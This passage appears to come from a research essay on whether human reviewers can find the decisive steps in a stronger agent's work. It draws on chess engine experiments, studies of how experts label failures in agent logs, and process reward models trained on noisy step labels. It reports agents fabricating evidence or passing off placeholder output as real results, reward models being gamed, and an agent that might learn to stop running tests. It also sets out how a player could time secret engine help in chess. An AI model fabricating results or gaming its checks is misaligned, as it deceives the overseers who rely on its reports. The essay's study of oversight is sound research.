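The oracle's score of 0.80 is not a suitable target for human reviewers, because the oracle knew exactly how this opponent would reply. It could choose a move that worked only because the opponent would blunder ten moves later, which a reviewer could not have known from the position. The score shows that much better choices existed, but not how many of them anyone could have recognised.

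### Unequal teams and the few decisions that matter

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three progressively stronger versions of Leela, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored about 0.5. In the least unequal team, both managers still improved on Leela alone, the expert more than the trained manager. In the other two teams, neither did. The oracle still improved considerably on Leela alone in all three.

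A manager's usefulness depends on how often each program is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose the manager recognises 80 percent of the cases where Maia's move is better than Leela's, and wrongly prefers Maia's move in 10 percent of the others. If each program has the better move in half of 100 disagreements, the manager chooses Maia's move 45 times and is right in 40 of them. If Maia has the better move in only 5 of the 100, the manager chooses Maia's move about 13 or 14 times and is right in only 4. The manager's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second most of its interventions do harm, and the team would do better to play Leela's move every time.

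Someone reviewing a much stronger agent is in the same position as this manager. If the agent is wrong in one disagreement out of twenty, the reviewer's objections are worth acting on only if their rate of false alarms is very low.

The oracle rarely chose the weaker program's move, yet the team gained a lot from those choices. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that there is a "small kernel of high-impact decisions", and that the other managers struggled because these decisions are so rare, but they did not rank the decisions by importance. The oracle's method may also have exaggerated the pattern, because it always assumed that the stronger program would continue the game, which favours moves that suit that program.

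If the inference is right, the percentage of steps a reviewer judges correctly is a poor measure of how useful the reviewer is. Suppose a game has 40 disagreements, two of which affect the result. A reviewer who judges 38 correctly may have missed those two, while one who judges only 25 correctly may have caught both.

No people took part in this experiment. The expert was an engine, Maia stood in for the human player, and the team members could not discuss their moves. In a real centaur team, the human can find out why the engine rates a move poorly by playing it on the board and watching the reply. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the freestyle teams probably used more sophisticated methods than passively choosing between two proposals.

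### Intervening a few times in a game

*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) measures the value of good timing directly, though its purpose is to find out how much a player would gain by secretly taking an engine's advice on only a few moves. In the simulations, two equally weakened copies of Stockfish play each other, and a full-strength copy can choose a move for White a limited number of times.

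Before each of White's moves, the helper samples ten moves that the weak player might make and ten of its own, and estimates White's expected score after each. It intervenes if its own moves score higher on average by at least a set threshold. With one intervention allowed, the best threshold was 0.205, or about a fifth of a game. With three allowed, the best thresholds were 0.133 for the first intervention, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third. The helper should therefore accept a smaller gain for its first intervention than for its last.

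Keren compared this with stepping in at random moments:

| Interventions allowed | White's score, random moments | White's score, chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 |

The same helper supplies the moves in both columns, so the difference is due to timing. One well-timed intervention scored higher than five random ones (0.585). Help on most moves evidently gains little, either because the weak player would have found something nearly as good or because a better move would barely change the result.

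The helper could time interventions well using only the game so far. Keren also tested a rule that estimates from the moves already played whether larger gaps are still to come. For one intervention, the researcher let the helper try both intervening immediately and waiting for the next suitable moment, and counted the better result, which added only 0.018 to the score. An impossible version that replayed the game with an intervention at each move in turn and kept the best result scored a perfect 1.0. But it needed to win only one of many replays, so it benefited from luck as well as good timing.

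All the players were engines. Keren found that people score about 0.08 less than engines from equally good positions, and suggests subtracting this difference when applying the results to human games. The score of 0.656 for one intervention would then become about 0.58.

More importantly for reviewing, the helper was much stronger than the player. It could find the better move and estimate what the weak player would do, whereas someone reviewing a superior agent can do neither reliably. Keren's results show how valuable it is to find the right moments, but not that a weaker reviewer can find them. A variation of the experiment could test this by having a club player choose the moment and the engine choose the move. Any improvement over random timing would measure the player's ability to notice important moments, separately from the ability to find a better move.

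### Advice that the player can follow

Keren's helper looks for the largest gap according to an engine. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) argue that a helper should also consider how well the person will play afterwards. They measure a recommended move's benefit by its advantage, assuming that the human plays the moves that follow.

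A helper that can intervene only once should do so in the position where the best move has the largest advantage, and recommend that move. In practice, the helper sees positions one at a time and must decide whether to intervene now or wait for a better chance that may not come.

Narayanan and colleagues estimated these advantages with a model trained on 256 million positions from Lichess, covering players rated from 400 to 2800. In simulations from 500,000 positions, with one intervention in each, the human-aware advice led to a higher expected score than Stockfish's advice at every rating. The difference was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but about 0.3 percentage points at 2400, since strong players can follow up more of Stockfish's moves.

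Stockfish's advice became better than the human-aware advice when the helper intervened often, because the player then made fewer of the later moves. For players rated 800, the human-aware advice was better until the helper was making about half of the moves, but for players rated 2400 it was better only until the helper was making about 5 percent of them.

The researchers also tested the method on 20 real players in 600 games. Each game began just after a move that was either the human-aware recommendation, Stockfish's recommendation or a typical human move. The player then finished the game against a program of about their own strength, with three minutes plus two seconds a move. Below a rating of 2000, players scored significantly better after the human-aware move than after the other two. Between 2000 and 2400, it made no difference whether the move came from the human-aware model or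 Stockfish.

These positions were far from typical because the researchers chose ones where the model predicted that its move would improve the expected score by at least 20 percentage points over both alternatives. The actual difference was above 35 points in the lowest rating group and disappeared in the highest, so the model predicted its size poorly. One possible reason is that strong human play is harder to imitate.

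The study tests which move to recommend once someone has decided to intervene. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of when to intervene, and the players never had to find the critical position. The result still affects what a reviewer should look for. If a person will take over from the agent, the best place to intervene may be a position where the agent's move was good but left the person with a game they couldn't handle, though the same intervention could make things worse if the agent will continue.

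### Whether players sense the critical moment

The time chess players spend on each move offers some evidence about whether people notice critical moments without being told. If players can sense that a decision matters, they should spend more time on it. Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent thinking in online chess reflects the value of computation*, compared the time players took with an engine-based estimate of how much their move could improve with further thought. Players thought longer when the estimated improvement was larger, and this relationship was stronger among better players.

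This suggests that people can notice decisive steps, and that they get better at it as their skill improves. But these people were choosing their own moves against opponents of roughly their own level, while a reviewer looks at someone else's decisions and may not notice the difficulties a superior agent creates. A player can also think for a long time about two moves that turn out to be equally good.

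Opponents can also learn from how long a player takes to move. Stephen and Cramton noticed that Dobrov had played the first few moves of one game instantly but was now taking two or three minutes over each, and concluded that Dobrov was no longer fully prepared. A reviewer might similarly use an agent's thinking time to find difficult decisions, if the agent uses more computation on them.

Nielsen's win over Rodo shows that a team can sense trouble too late. Rodo, playing White, spent 14 seconds on move 35 and overlooked the reply, a quiet rook move. Nielsen believed that White was lost after it. Rodo then spent 19 of the team's remaining 23 minutes on move 36. The 14 seconds may understate how long Rodo considered move 35, because Nielsen had just thought for almost 18 minutes and Rodo could have used that time as well. Still, if Nielsen is right, a team with engines spent most of its remaining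 time on a position that was already lost.

Even Nielsen, who had won the game and analysed it with engines, could not say exactly where Rodo had gone wrong. Nielsen wrote that finding the decisive error would take hours of analysis.

### More time, and better engines

Correspondence chess gives people those hours. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Their position is close to that of the club player who has a month with a game, except that they can think before a move instead of after it. At the top level, nearly all games now end in draws.

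With so many draws, it is hard to tell what the people contribute. They may steer the engines away from rare mistakes, or the engines may draw just as reliably alone. The freestyle finals were already moving toward more draws in 2007. Jochen Rindfleisch, who drew all nine games in the fifth final, suspected that teams rarely won from an equal position once the opening was over. When neither side makes a mistake that changes the result, there is no decisive step to find, even with extra time.

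More direct evidence about what people add to a system that outperforms them comes from outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

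The second case is the relevant one for reviewing a superior agent, and it fits what happened to the managers as Leela grew stronger. But most of the experiments concerned separate decisions, such as diagnoses, in which the person usually made the final decision. A reviewer who can only ask the agent to look again at a particular step can do less damage, because a false alarm uses some computing time but the agent can keep its original move.

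## Finding the decisive step in the logs of language-model agents

A reviewer who wants a software agent to re-examine a step has to find that step in the agent's log. The log of one task can contain the user's request, the model's written reasoning, commands and their output, web pages, edited files and, if several agents work together, their messages to each other. Most research on reading these logs concerns failures, because developers want to fix them. Reviewers of a failure know that something went wrong, which gives them an advantage over reviewers of a strong agent's success.

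### How a log differs from a chess game

Every chess move is one decision, but one step in an agent's log may be a remark that it will now open a file, and the next may rewrite the whole file. The number of steps also depends on who counts them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the logs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents that browse the web and work with files. One dataset splits the choice of the next agent into several steps, so its Magentic-One logs appear to have almost 80 steps, although the team called a language model only about 29 times per task. Two reviewers who blame the same decision could therefore give different step numbers.

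A log also contains the agent's own account of what it is doing, which can save a reviewer a lot of work but may be false. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that when no model could solve a programming task, the agents often made up evidence, presented placeholder output as real results or stopped early.

Agents also depend on tools and websites that the reviewer may have to check separately. If an agent searches the web and finds nothing, either the information wasn't there or the agent missed it. To tell which, the annotators who worked with Zhang and colleagues had to go through the browser history and visit the sites themselves.

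Many logs record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent reports sales for the wrong year, a reviewer reading such a log may not be able to tell whether that agent ignored the year in its instructions or another agent never passed the year on. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures that Zhang's team had collected and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 percent of them from such a log.

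Finally, no engine can evaluate an agent's unfinished run. A test or a reference answer often shows whether the finished work is right, but estimating the agent's chances at step 12 would require restarting it from there many times. Chess researchers use engines to grade human annotators, but researchers studying agents use human annotators' answers to grade everything else, so it matters how the annotators arrive at them.

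### How experts label failures

Zhang and colleagues published their 184 labelled failures in 2025 as a dataset called Who&When. The logs come from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, which people designed. Logs from the algorithm-assembled systems have at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One's have up to 130.

Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, an expert named the agent and the step responsible, explained the mistake, and flagged the label if they had any doubt. The three then discussed the flagged cases until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked labels that another had written. The experts flagged 15 to 30 percent of their labels as uncertain, and the work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

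Much of the difficulty came from logs in which several agents made mistakes. The experts had to pick the most severe one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective. Their formal definition is based on the earliest decisive error, regardless of severity, which could be a different step.

For their own dataset, TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues recorded what each agent received as well as what it wrote. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. Three annotators with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems followed almost the same procedure as Zhang's experts, but this time the researchers measured agreement before any discussion. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

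α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much the annotators disagreed, and D_e is how much they would have disagreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance matters because two people who guess will agree far more often on a log with five steps than on one with a hundred.

Alpha, the measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Higher agreement on the agent is to be expected, since a log has far fewer agents than steps. As a rough illustration, suppose a log has 20 steps, all equally likely to be blamed, and only exact matches count as agreement. Two people guessing would disagree 95 percent of the time, so an alpha of 0.64 would mean that two annotators named different steps in about 34 percent of logs. It is unclear how many logs these figures cover. Chen and colleagues write that they divided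 the logs evenly among the annotators, but alpha can only be calculated from logs that at least two people labelled.

The instructions also affect which step the annotators choose. TraceElephant's annotators looked for the point where failure became inevitable, taking into account what each agent was supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, they would blame the checker. Under Zhang's rule, they would blame the agent that invented the fact. Two annotators following different instructions could therefore choose different steps in the same log without either making a mistake.

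### Tracing back from a failed test

The programming agents that Li and colleagues studied leave better evidence, because their tasks end with automatic tests. The researchers labelled more than 3,300 runs themselves. Each annotator took a set of tasks and got to know each one well by reading all the attempts at it, which came from up to 15 combinations of model and software. Annotators also had the reference solution and could enter the environment where the agent had worked.

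For a failed run, the annotator started from the failing test and looked for the step that had directly produced the error. They then looked for the earlier decision behind that step, and continued until there was no earlier mistake. In an invented example, a test fails because a table has no "price" column. The agent wrote the table at step 40 using a template it had written at step 22 without opening the file that lists the required columns, so the annotator would label step 22.

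Two annotators independently labelled a random 15 percent of the runs. Their agreement on the critical step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The method probably helped, because it gives everyone the same starting point and a reason for each move backward. But some of the agreement may come from shared conventions. For example, the guidelines required annotators to mark ambiguous steps as incorrect, which raises agreement whether or not those steps did any harm.

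Tracing backward also saves the annotator a lot of irrelevant reading. Li and colleagues found that agents often committed early to a wrong idea and then spent the rest of the run on repeated searches and failed edits. Raising GPT-5's limit from 20 rounds to 40 increased its success rate from 45.5 to 47.1 percent, and raising it to 150 or more brought no further gain. Most of the log of a long failed run may therefore come after the decisive mistake.

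The method works less well when the mistake was an omission. If the agent never opened the file with the required columns, an annotator can blame the template, as in the example, or any earlier point where a careful agent would have opened the file. The method also has no error to start from if every test passes.

### Agreement without a test

Experts can agree and still be wrong, as most chess annotators were about Karpov's queen move. The labels in Who&When are especially hard to judge by agreement, because the experts discussed doubtful cases until they agreed and could see one another's labels when they checked them.

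Zhang and colleagues relied on the experts' consensus. A better test would be to correct the step the experts blamed, let the agents continue and see whether the task succeeds. It would need a comparison in which someone corrects a different step, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

Chen and colleagues did rerun their agents, but to test a program's guesses about which step caused the failure. The program proposed up to three steps, then replayed the run, changed the agent's input at the suspected step and checked whether the next three steps improved. The researchers then scored the program's final answer against the human labels, so a program that found the real cause would have lost a point if the human label was wrong.

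They didn't let these reruns continue to the end because many failures came from flaws in the overall system design, so correcting one step might not have saved the task. This reason is sensible, but it casts doubt on the labels. If no single correction would have led to success, the log has no decisive step as Zhang's team defined it, yet the annotators still had to name one.

Li and colleagues let agents that had failed a task try again, with a diagnosis of the first attempt at the start of their instructions. All the models solved some of the tasks they had failed before. But the diagnosis came from the researchers' software, not from the human annotators, and a hint at the start can help without identifying the exact step that went wrong. In all three projects, then, the human labels are informed opinions that nobody checked by intervening.

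### Which sentence mattered

A 2025 experiment used interventions to identify which sentences in a model's reasoning were crucial to a later sentence, a narrower question than what caused a failure. The researchers had two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve grade-school arithmetic problems and write out their reasoning. They split the reasoning into sentences, chose one as the target, deleted a single earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again from what was left. Another program rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. If the two differed substantially, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as crucial to the target.

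Eighty participants answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw the problem and the reasoning up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked as options. One was crucial, and deleting any of the other three had made little difference. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the crucial sentence.

Participants chose the crucial sentence 29 percent of the time, while guessing would have given 25 percent. With 4,000 answers, that difference is probably not luck, but it is very small. The best participant got 48 percent right and the worst 12 percent. People who had a technical education or often used AI did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

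Agreement among participants didn't help much either. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of the participants chose the same sentence, far more often than chance would produce, so they apparently shared an idea of how the reasoning worked. But that sentence was the crucial one only about 40 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42 percent).

A lack of mathematical skill can't explain this result, because the problems were easy for adults and the participants could follow every calculation. A club player, by contrast, fails to understand an engine's move partly because the chess is too hard. Participants were right 38 percent of the time for text written by DeepSeek-R1 but only 21 percent for text written by Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing.

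However, a sentence can strongly affect the next sentence without affecting the answer. In one problem, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of the price. The model calculated the total as $64 and then wrote the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" The crucial sentence for this target was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model skipped the question and stated the total cost. Most people instead chose the sentence that calculated the discounted price, which is still the right choice for explaining why the model arrived at $64.

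The same problem affects some of the questions that people got right. In a question about a dance class, deleting the crucial sentence changed how the model calculated a quarter of 16. It multiplied by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, which gives the same result.

Some of the official answers are also open to doubt because the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' writing, so each model always produced the words it rated most likely. If two continuations were almost equally likely, deleting a trivial remark could have changed which one the model produced. Generating many continuations with the randomness on would have shown whether deleting the sentence had a large effect or a tiny one.

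Other errors were more clearly the participants' own. In a problem about the numbers of sheep in three cities, the target was the statement that if Seattle had 20 sheep, Charleston would have 4 times 20. Most people chose an early statement that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention made no difference. A careful reader could have worked out that the crucial sentence was the one that gave Seattle's number.

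The objection is therefore right about what the experiment measured, though it doesn't excuse all the wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict what makes a model write its next sentence, so a reviewer who explains an agent's behaviour by reading its reasoning will often be wrong. The experiment is much weaker evidence that people can't find the step that decides the result. To test that, the researchers would have to let the model finish after each deletion and count how often the final answer changed.

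### Finding errors and finding key steps

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares these two kinds of judgement more directly. Its 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, read short solutions by GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. The solutions averaged about four steps and came in six formats. In one part, participants read correct solutions and chose the step that led most directly to the answer. In another, they read a mixture of correct solutions and solutions with one error planted by the researchers, and tried to find the error.

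| Format of the solution | Agreement on the key step (alpha) | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.34 | 60% | 12.5% |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 0.30 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0.37 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 0.26 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 0.19 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
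| General template, then solution | 0.11 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants found more than half of the errors in every format, and nearly all of them when the format was simple step-by-step reasoning. But they agreed only slightly on which step of a correct solution mattered most, even though most solutions had only three or four steps. One likely reason is that a planted error contradicts something else on the page, such as a number in the problem, while judging the importance of a correct step requires imagining what would have happened without it.

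The question itself may have caused some of the disagreement, since one person may choose the last calculation because it leads most directly to the answer, and another may choose the insight that made the calculation possible. Lim and colleagues measured only agreement on this question because they thought a correct answer would be hard to define. The percentages for errors are imprecise because each is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and the formats didn't all contain errors from the same set of problems.

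Participants were poor judges of which format helped them. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. The format that gave a plan and then a solution was the most popular overall, and it produced the second most false alarms. A developer who chose a log viewer based on reviewers' preferences could easily choose one that made their reviews worse.

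These results concern correct solutions, so they are more relevant to a successful agent than the failure datasets are. But the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved in all six formats, and most adults could solve many of them too. On harder problems, readers would probably miss more errors, and there is little reason to expect them to agree more about the key step.

### Blame after a delayed result

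People may also have trouble identifying the decisive step in their own work. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a naval computer game that lasted up to seven minutes and gave each player five aircraft. Once a minute, the player decided how many aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence, and another recommended a number for attack. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

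The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack in the next game. They did this much less after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decision, and suggest that the players associated losing with having too few aircraft in reserve.

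The researchers inferred what the players blamed from what they changed in the next game, rather than asking them, and the players could have had other reasons for a change. The difficulty also varied from game to game. Scores tended to be good in easy games and bad in hard ones, and for 16 of the 26 players a hard game always came straight after an easy one. Some players may have changed their tactics because they could see a stronger or weaker enemy, not because of the previous result.

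The players also had less information than someone reading a log. They could see a running score, but had to decide within 30 seconds and had no record to study between games. They were much like a developer who sees only whether an agent succeeded, changes something that seems related and tries again. A log should help such a developer if they read it before deciding what to change.

### Successful runs by stronger agents

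None of these studies asked people to find the decisive steps in successful work by an agent that was better at the task than they were. Li and colleagues came closest with complete logs. In runs that passed every test, their annotators marked redundant steps and attempts that the agent later reversed. The researchers estimated that about 22 percent of the steps in successful runs were ineffective, compared with 40 percent in failed ones.

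But removing the useless steps doesn't identify the decisive ones. Most of the remaining steps may be routine, such as opening the right file or running the tests. Some of the attempts the agent reversed may also have mattered. A wrong repair may produce a new error message from which the agent learns where the fault is, and it might never have found the solution otherwise.

The annotators in the failure studies also had help that reviewers of a superior agent may lack. Li's team had a reference solution for every task, while the agents they reviewed solved fewer than 40 percent of the tasks under each of the four agent frameworks, so the annotators knew more than the agent about the tasks it failed. A reviewer who doesn't know how to solve the task would have to work out from the log alone whether an unusual step was a mistake, a lucky guess or the idea that made the solution possible. Such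 reviewers would probably fall short of the agreement figures of 0.64 to 0.73.

Li and colleagues found that successful runs moved forward more steadily, with less going back and forth between stages of the work. A strong agent's log could therefore be easier to read, because it would contain fewer dead ends. But a smooth run also gives a reviewer fewer signs of difficulty.

Researchers could test directly whether reviewers can identify decisive steps, using tasks that an agent completes and the reviewers cannot. The reviewers would name the steps on which they thought the success depended. The researchers would then replace each of those steps with a weaker agent's choice, let the original agent continue from there many times, and do the same for steps chosen at random. If the success rate fell further after the reviewers' steps were replaced than after the random ones were, the reviewers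 would have identified steps that mattered more than random ones. A very strong agent might recover from almost any replacement, as a strong model can finish a mathematics problem from a bad step, so the researchers would also need to repeat the test with a weaker agent continuing.

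## What reviewers' step labels do in training

Suppose a developer has thousands of agent logs in which reviewers have marked the steps they think were wrong. The agent will rarely repeat those exact steps, so the developer usually trains a second model, called a process reward model, on the marks to predict how a reviewer would mark new steps. The agent then practises on new tasks, the process reward model scores each step, and training makes high-scoring steps more likely. Because the process reward model learns to imitate the reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgements, training spreads both to similar steps.

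### Learning to predict a reviewer's marks

The best-known example comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each line of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mainly chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

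The labels stop at the first incorrect step. This suits a mathematical solution, where one error usually invalidates the steps after it. But an agent can recover from an error, as White did in the invented chess game when Black missed the attack, so the first error in a log may not be the decisive one.

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution:

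score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This rule penalizes long solutions. A solution with forty sound steps, each given a probability of 0.98, scores 0.45, while a five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and a doubtful one at 0.6 scores 0.55.

To test the model, the researchers generated many solutions to each of 500 problems and had it score them. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each question, the model picked a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time. On the same questions, an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether final answers are right, picked a correct answer 63.8 percent of the time, and the most common answer was correct 61.3 percent of the time. The advantage may depend on difficulty, since Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two kinds of supervision performed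 about equally on grade-school problems.

Lightman and colleagues used the process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training is a harsher test of a reward model, because an agent trained on its scores will drift towards whatever it overrates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection to process reward models in general, arguing that a learned judge of steps can be gamed, which an exact check of the result was supposed to prevent.

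Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to do without human labellers. Many estimate a step's quality from rollouts, which are continuations played to the end. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two other approaches. One derives step scores from outcome labels alone, and the other has a language model write an analysis of a step before judging it. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains judges that write such analyses, without correct answers to learn from. For mathematical proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from formal proof checking to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language.

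Each of these sources works better for some kinds of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents before answering a question, and its step labels come from another language model. The research team labelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with that model on 84 percent of steps. In a comparison with frontier models, agreement corrected for chance was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to say whether a thought contributed something new and useful. Of the three judgments, the one about reasoning steps is closest to deciding which steps mattered.

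Careful labels also still matter for locating mistakes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model trained on machine-made pseudo-labels did very poorly at finding the first error in a solution, and the best model in the comparison used additional large-scale step labels.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

The harm a reviewer's mistakes do depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, an agent might try to repair a program in 40 steps and always fail because it edits a settings file at step 12 without opening it first. At step 38 it runs the tests, which produce many error messages. Two reviewers each mark one step in every log, and each correctly marks step 12 in 30 percent of logs. The first reviewer picks another step at random in the other 70 percent. The second blames the test run in 60 percent of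 logs and picks at random in the remaining 10 percent.

| Marks in 1,000 logs | Reviewer who guesses | Reviewer who blames the test run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 12, the decisive error | 300 | 300 |
| Step 38, the test run | 18 | 600 |
| Each other step | 18 | 3 |

The guessing reviewer is wrong 70 percent of the time, but still marks the decisive error about 17 times as often as any other step. A process reward model trained on these labels would mainly learn to penalise editing a file without reading it. The other reviewer is right equally often, but that reviewer's labels penalise the test run twice as heavily as the decisive error. The agent might learn to stop running tests, and it would then still make the mistake without anyone seeing the error messages.

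More labels help only when reviewers guess independently, because the decisive error will then almost certainly get the most votes if there are many reviewers. If many reviewers share the habit of blaming the test run, the test run will almost certainly win instead. Reviewers' accuracy and their agreement with one another, two figures from the studies of agent logs, therefore can't show whether their labels are safe to train on. A developer also needs to know which steps reviewers blame when they are wrong.

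Real logs are never identical, so a process reward model has to average over steps that only look alike. This averaging helps when a reviewer is guessing, as long as the guesses are unrelated to what the steps look like.

Random mistakes still have a price. Suppose a reviewer judges every step and gets each one wrong with probability η. A bad step then receives a bad mark with probability 1 − η and a good step with probability η, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

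(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

The number of labels needed to detect the difference grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2η)², where η is the reviewers' error rate. The developer needs about six times as many labels at a 30 percent error rate as with error-free labels, and about a hundred times as many at 45 percent. Even a reviewer who labels 90 percent of steps correctly will falsely mark about four steps in a 40-step log with one error, so someone reading a single log should expect most of the marks to be wrong.

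*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) works out what such errors do inside training. Take a process reward model that already estimates correctly that a step has probability q of being right. It has nothing more to learn about that step, but each new label still pushes it one way or the other. The average squared size of the push is proportional to

(1 − 4η) × q(1 − q) + η

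For a step that is 95 percent likely to be right, a labeling error rate of 10 percent nearly triples this quantity, from 0.048 to 0.129, so most of the change in the model comes from labeling errors.

### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the difference between random and patterned mistakes directly. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

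performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means the student scored no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues kept the labels' accuracy the same and changed only the kind of mistake. The student became substantially more accurate than the labels when their mistakes were random, but hardly improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. In another experiment, they made the supervisor's opinion easy to copy by adding it to every question, and the fraction of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, which would make human reviewers' habits easy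 to learn.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training a language model on wrong answers to mathematics problems gave 8 to 10 percent lower accuracy than training on clean data. Their evidence concerns labels on final answers, not on steps. Earlier studies had reported that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were right, and they removed these before training. The wrong answers came from the model being trained, so it could earn rewards by repeating its own mistakes.

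Replacing the correct answers with random integers was worse still and left the model less accurate than before training. This is consistent with the example of the guessing reviewer, who was right 30 percent of the time, because random errors average out only if the labels also contain some true signal, and random integers contain none.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset that asks models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 62 percent of them. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent, a fairly small loss given how many were wrong. Training methods designed to cope with wrong labels may not reduce that loss. In the mathematics experiments, they did about as well as the basic method when half the answers were wrong. Some of them also assume that errors occur independently across questions,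 whereas people tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of question.

### What people's marks measure

Before a developer can train on reviewers' marks, someone has to decide what a mark means. A reviewer who prefers one stretch of play to another might be adding up the visible rewards, such as captured pieces, or estimating the advantage of each step, which includes its effect on later play.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares these explanations using a simple game about a delivery van. Each move on an ordinary road costs 1 dollar, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. If one van drives two squares towards its destination and another drives two squares away, both have spent 2 dollars, so their visible reward gives no reason to prefer either. But every square in the wrong direction costs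 a dollar now and another to undo it. Knox and colleagues call the total loss compared with perfect driving the regret. It equals the sum of the steps' advantages under perfect play, with the sign reversed. The regret is 0 for the first van and 4 for the second.

The researchers taught people the rules, let them drive the van, and then asked them to compare pairs of short drives. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the visible-reward model, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin toss would give 0.69. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57 percent, and the visible-reward model about 54 percent. The preferences were therefore noisy under either model, but people did take the future into account.

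This is encouraging for step labels, since the developer wants to know each step's advantage. However, the participants were judging a game they could play reasonably well. Knox and colleagues note that their model assumes people can recognise optimal play when they see it, which is less true of people with less expertise. A club player reviewing an engine's moves may try to mark each move's advantage but be unable to estimate it.

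Instructions can change what people try to measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people trained to judge by regret or by visible reward gave preferences that better fitted the rule they were taught. But that training also taught them the rules and rewards of a small grid world. Telling the club player to think about advantage does not give them the chess ability they need to judge it.

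### Marking down what the reviewer can't follow

Reviewers are also likely to make a systematic mistake whenever the agent is better than they are. They will understand and approve its ordinary good steps but mark down some of its best ones.

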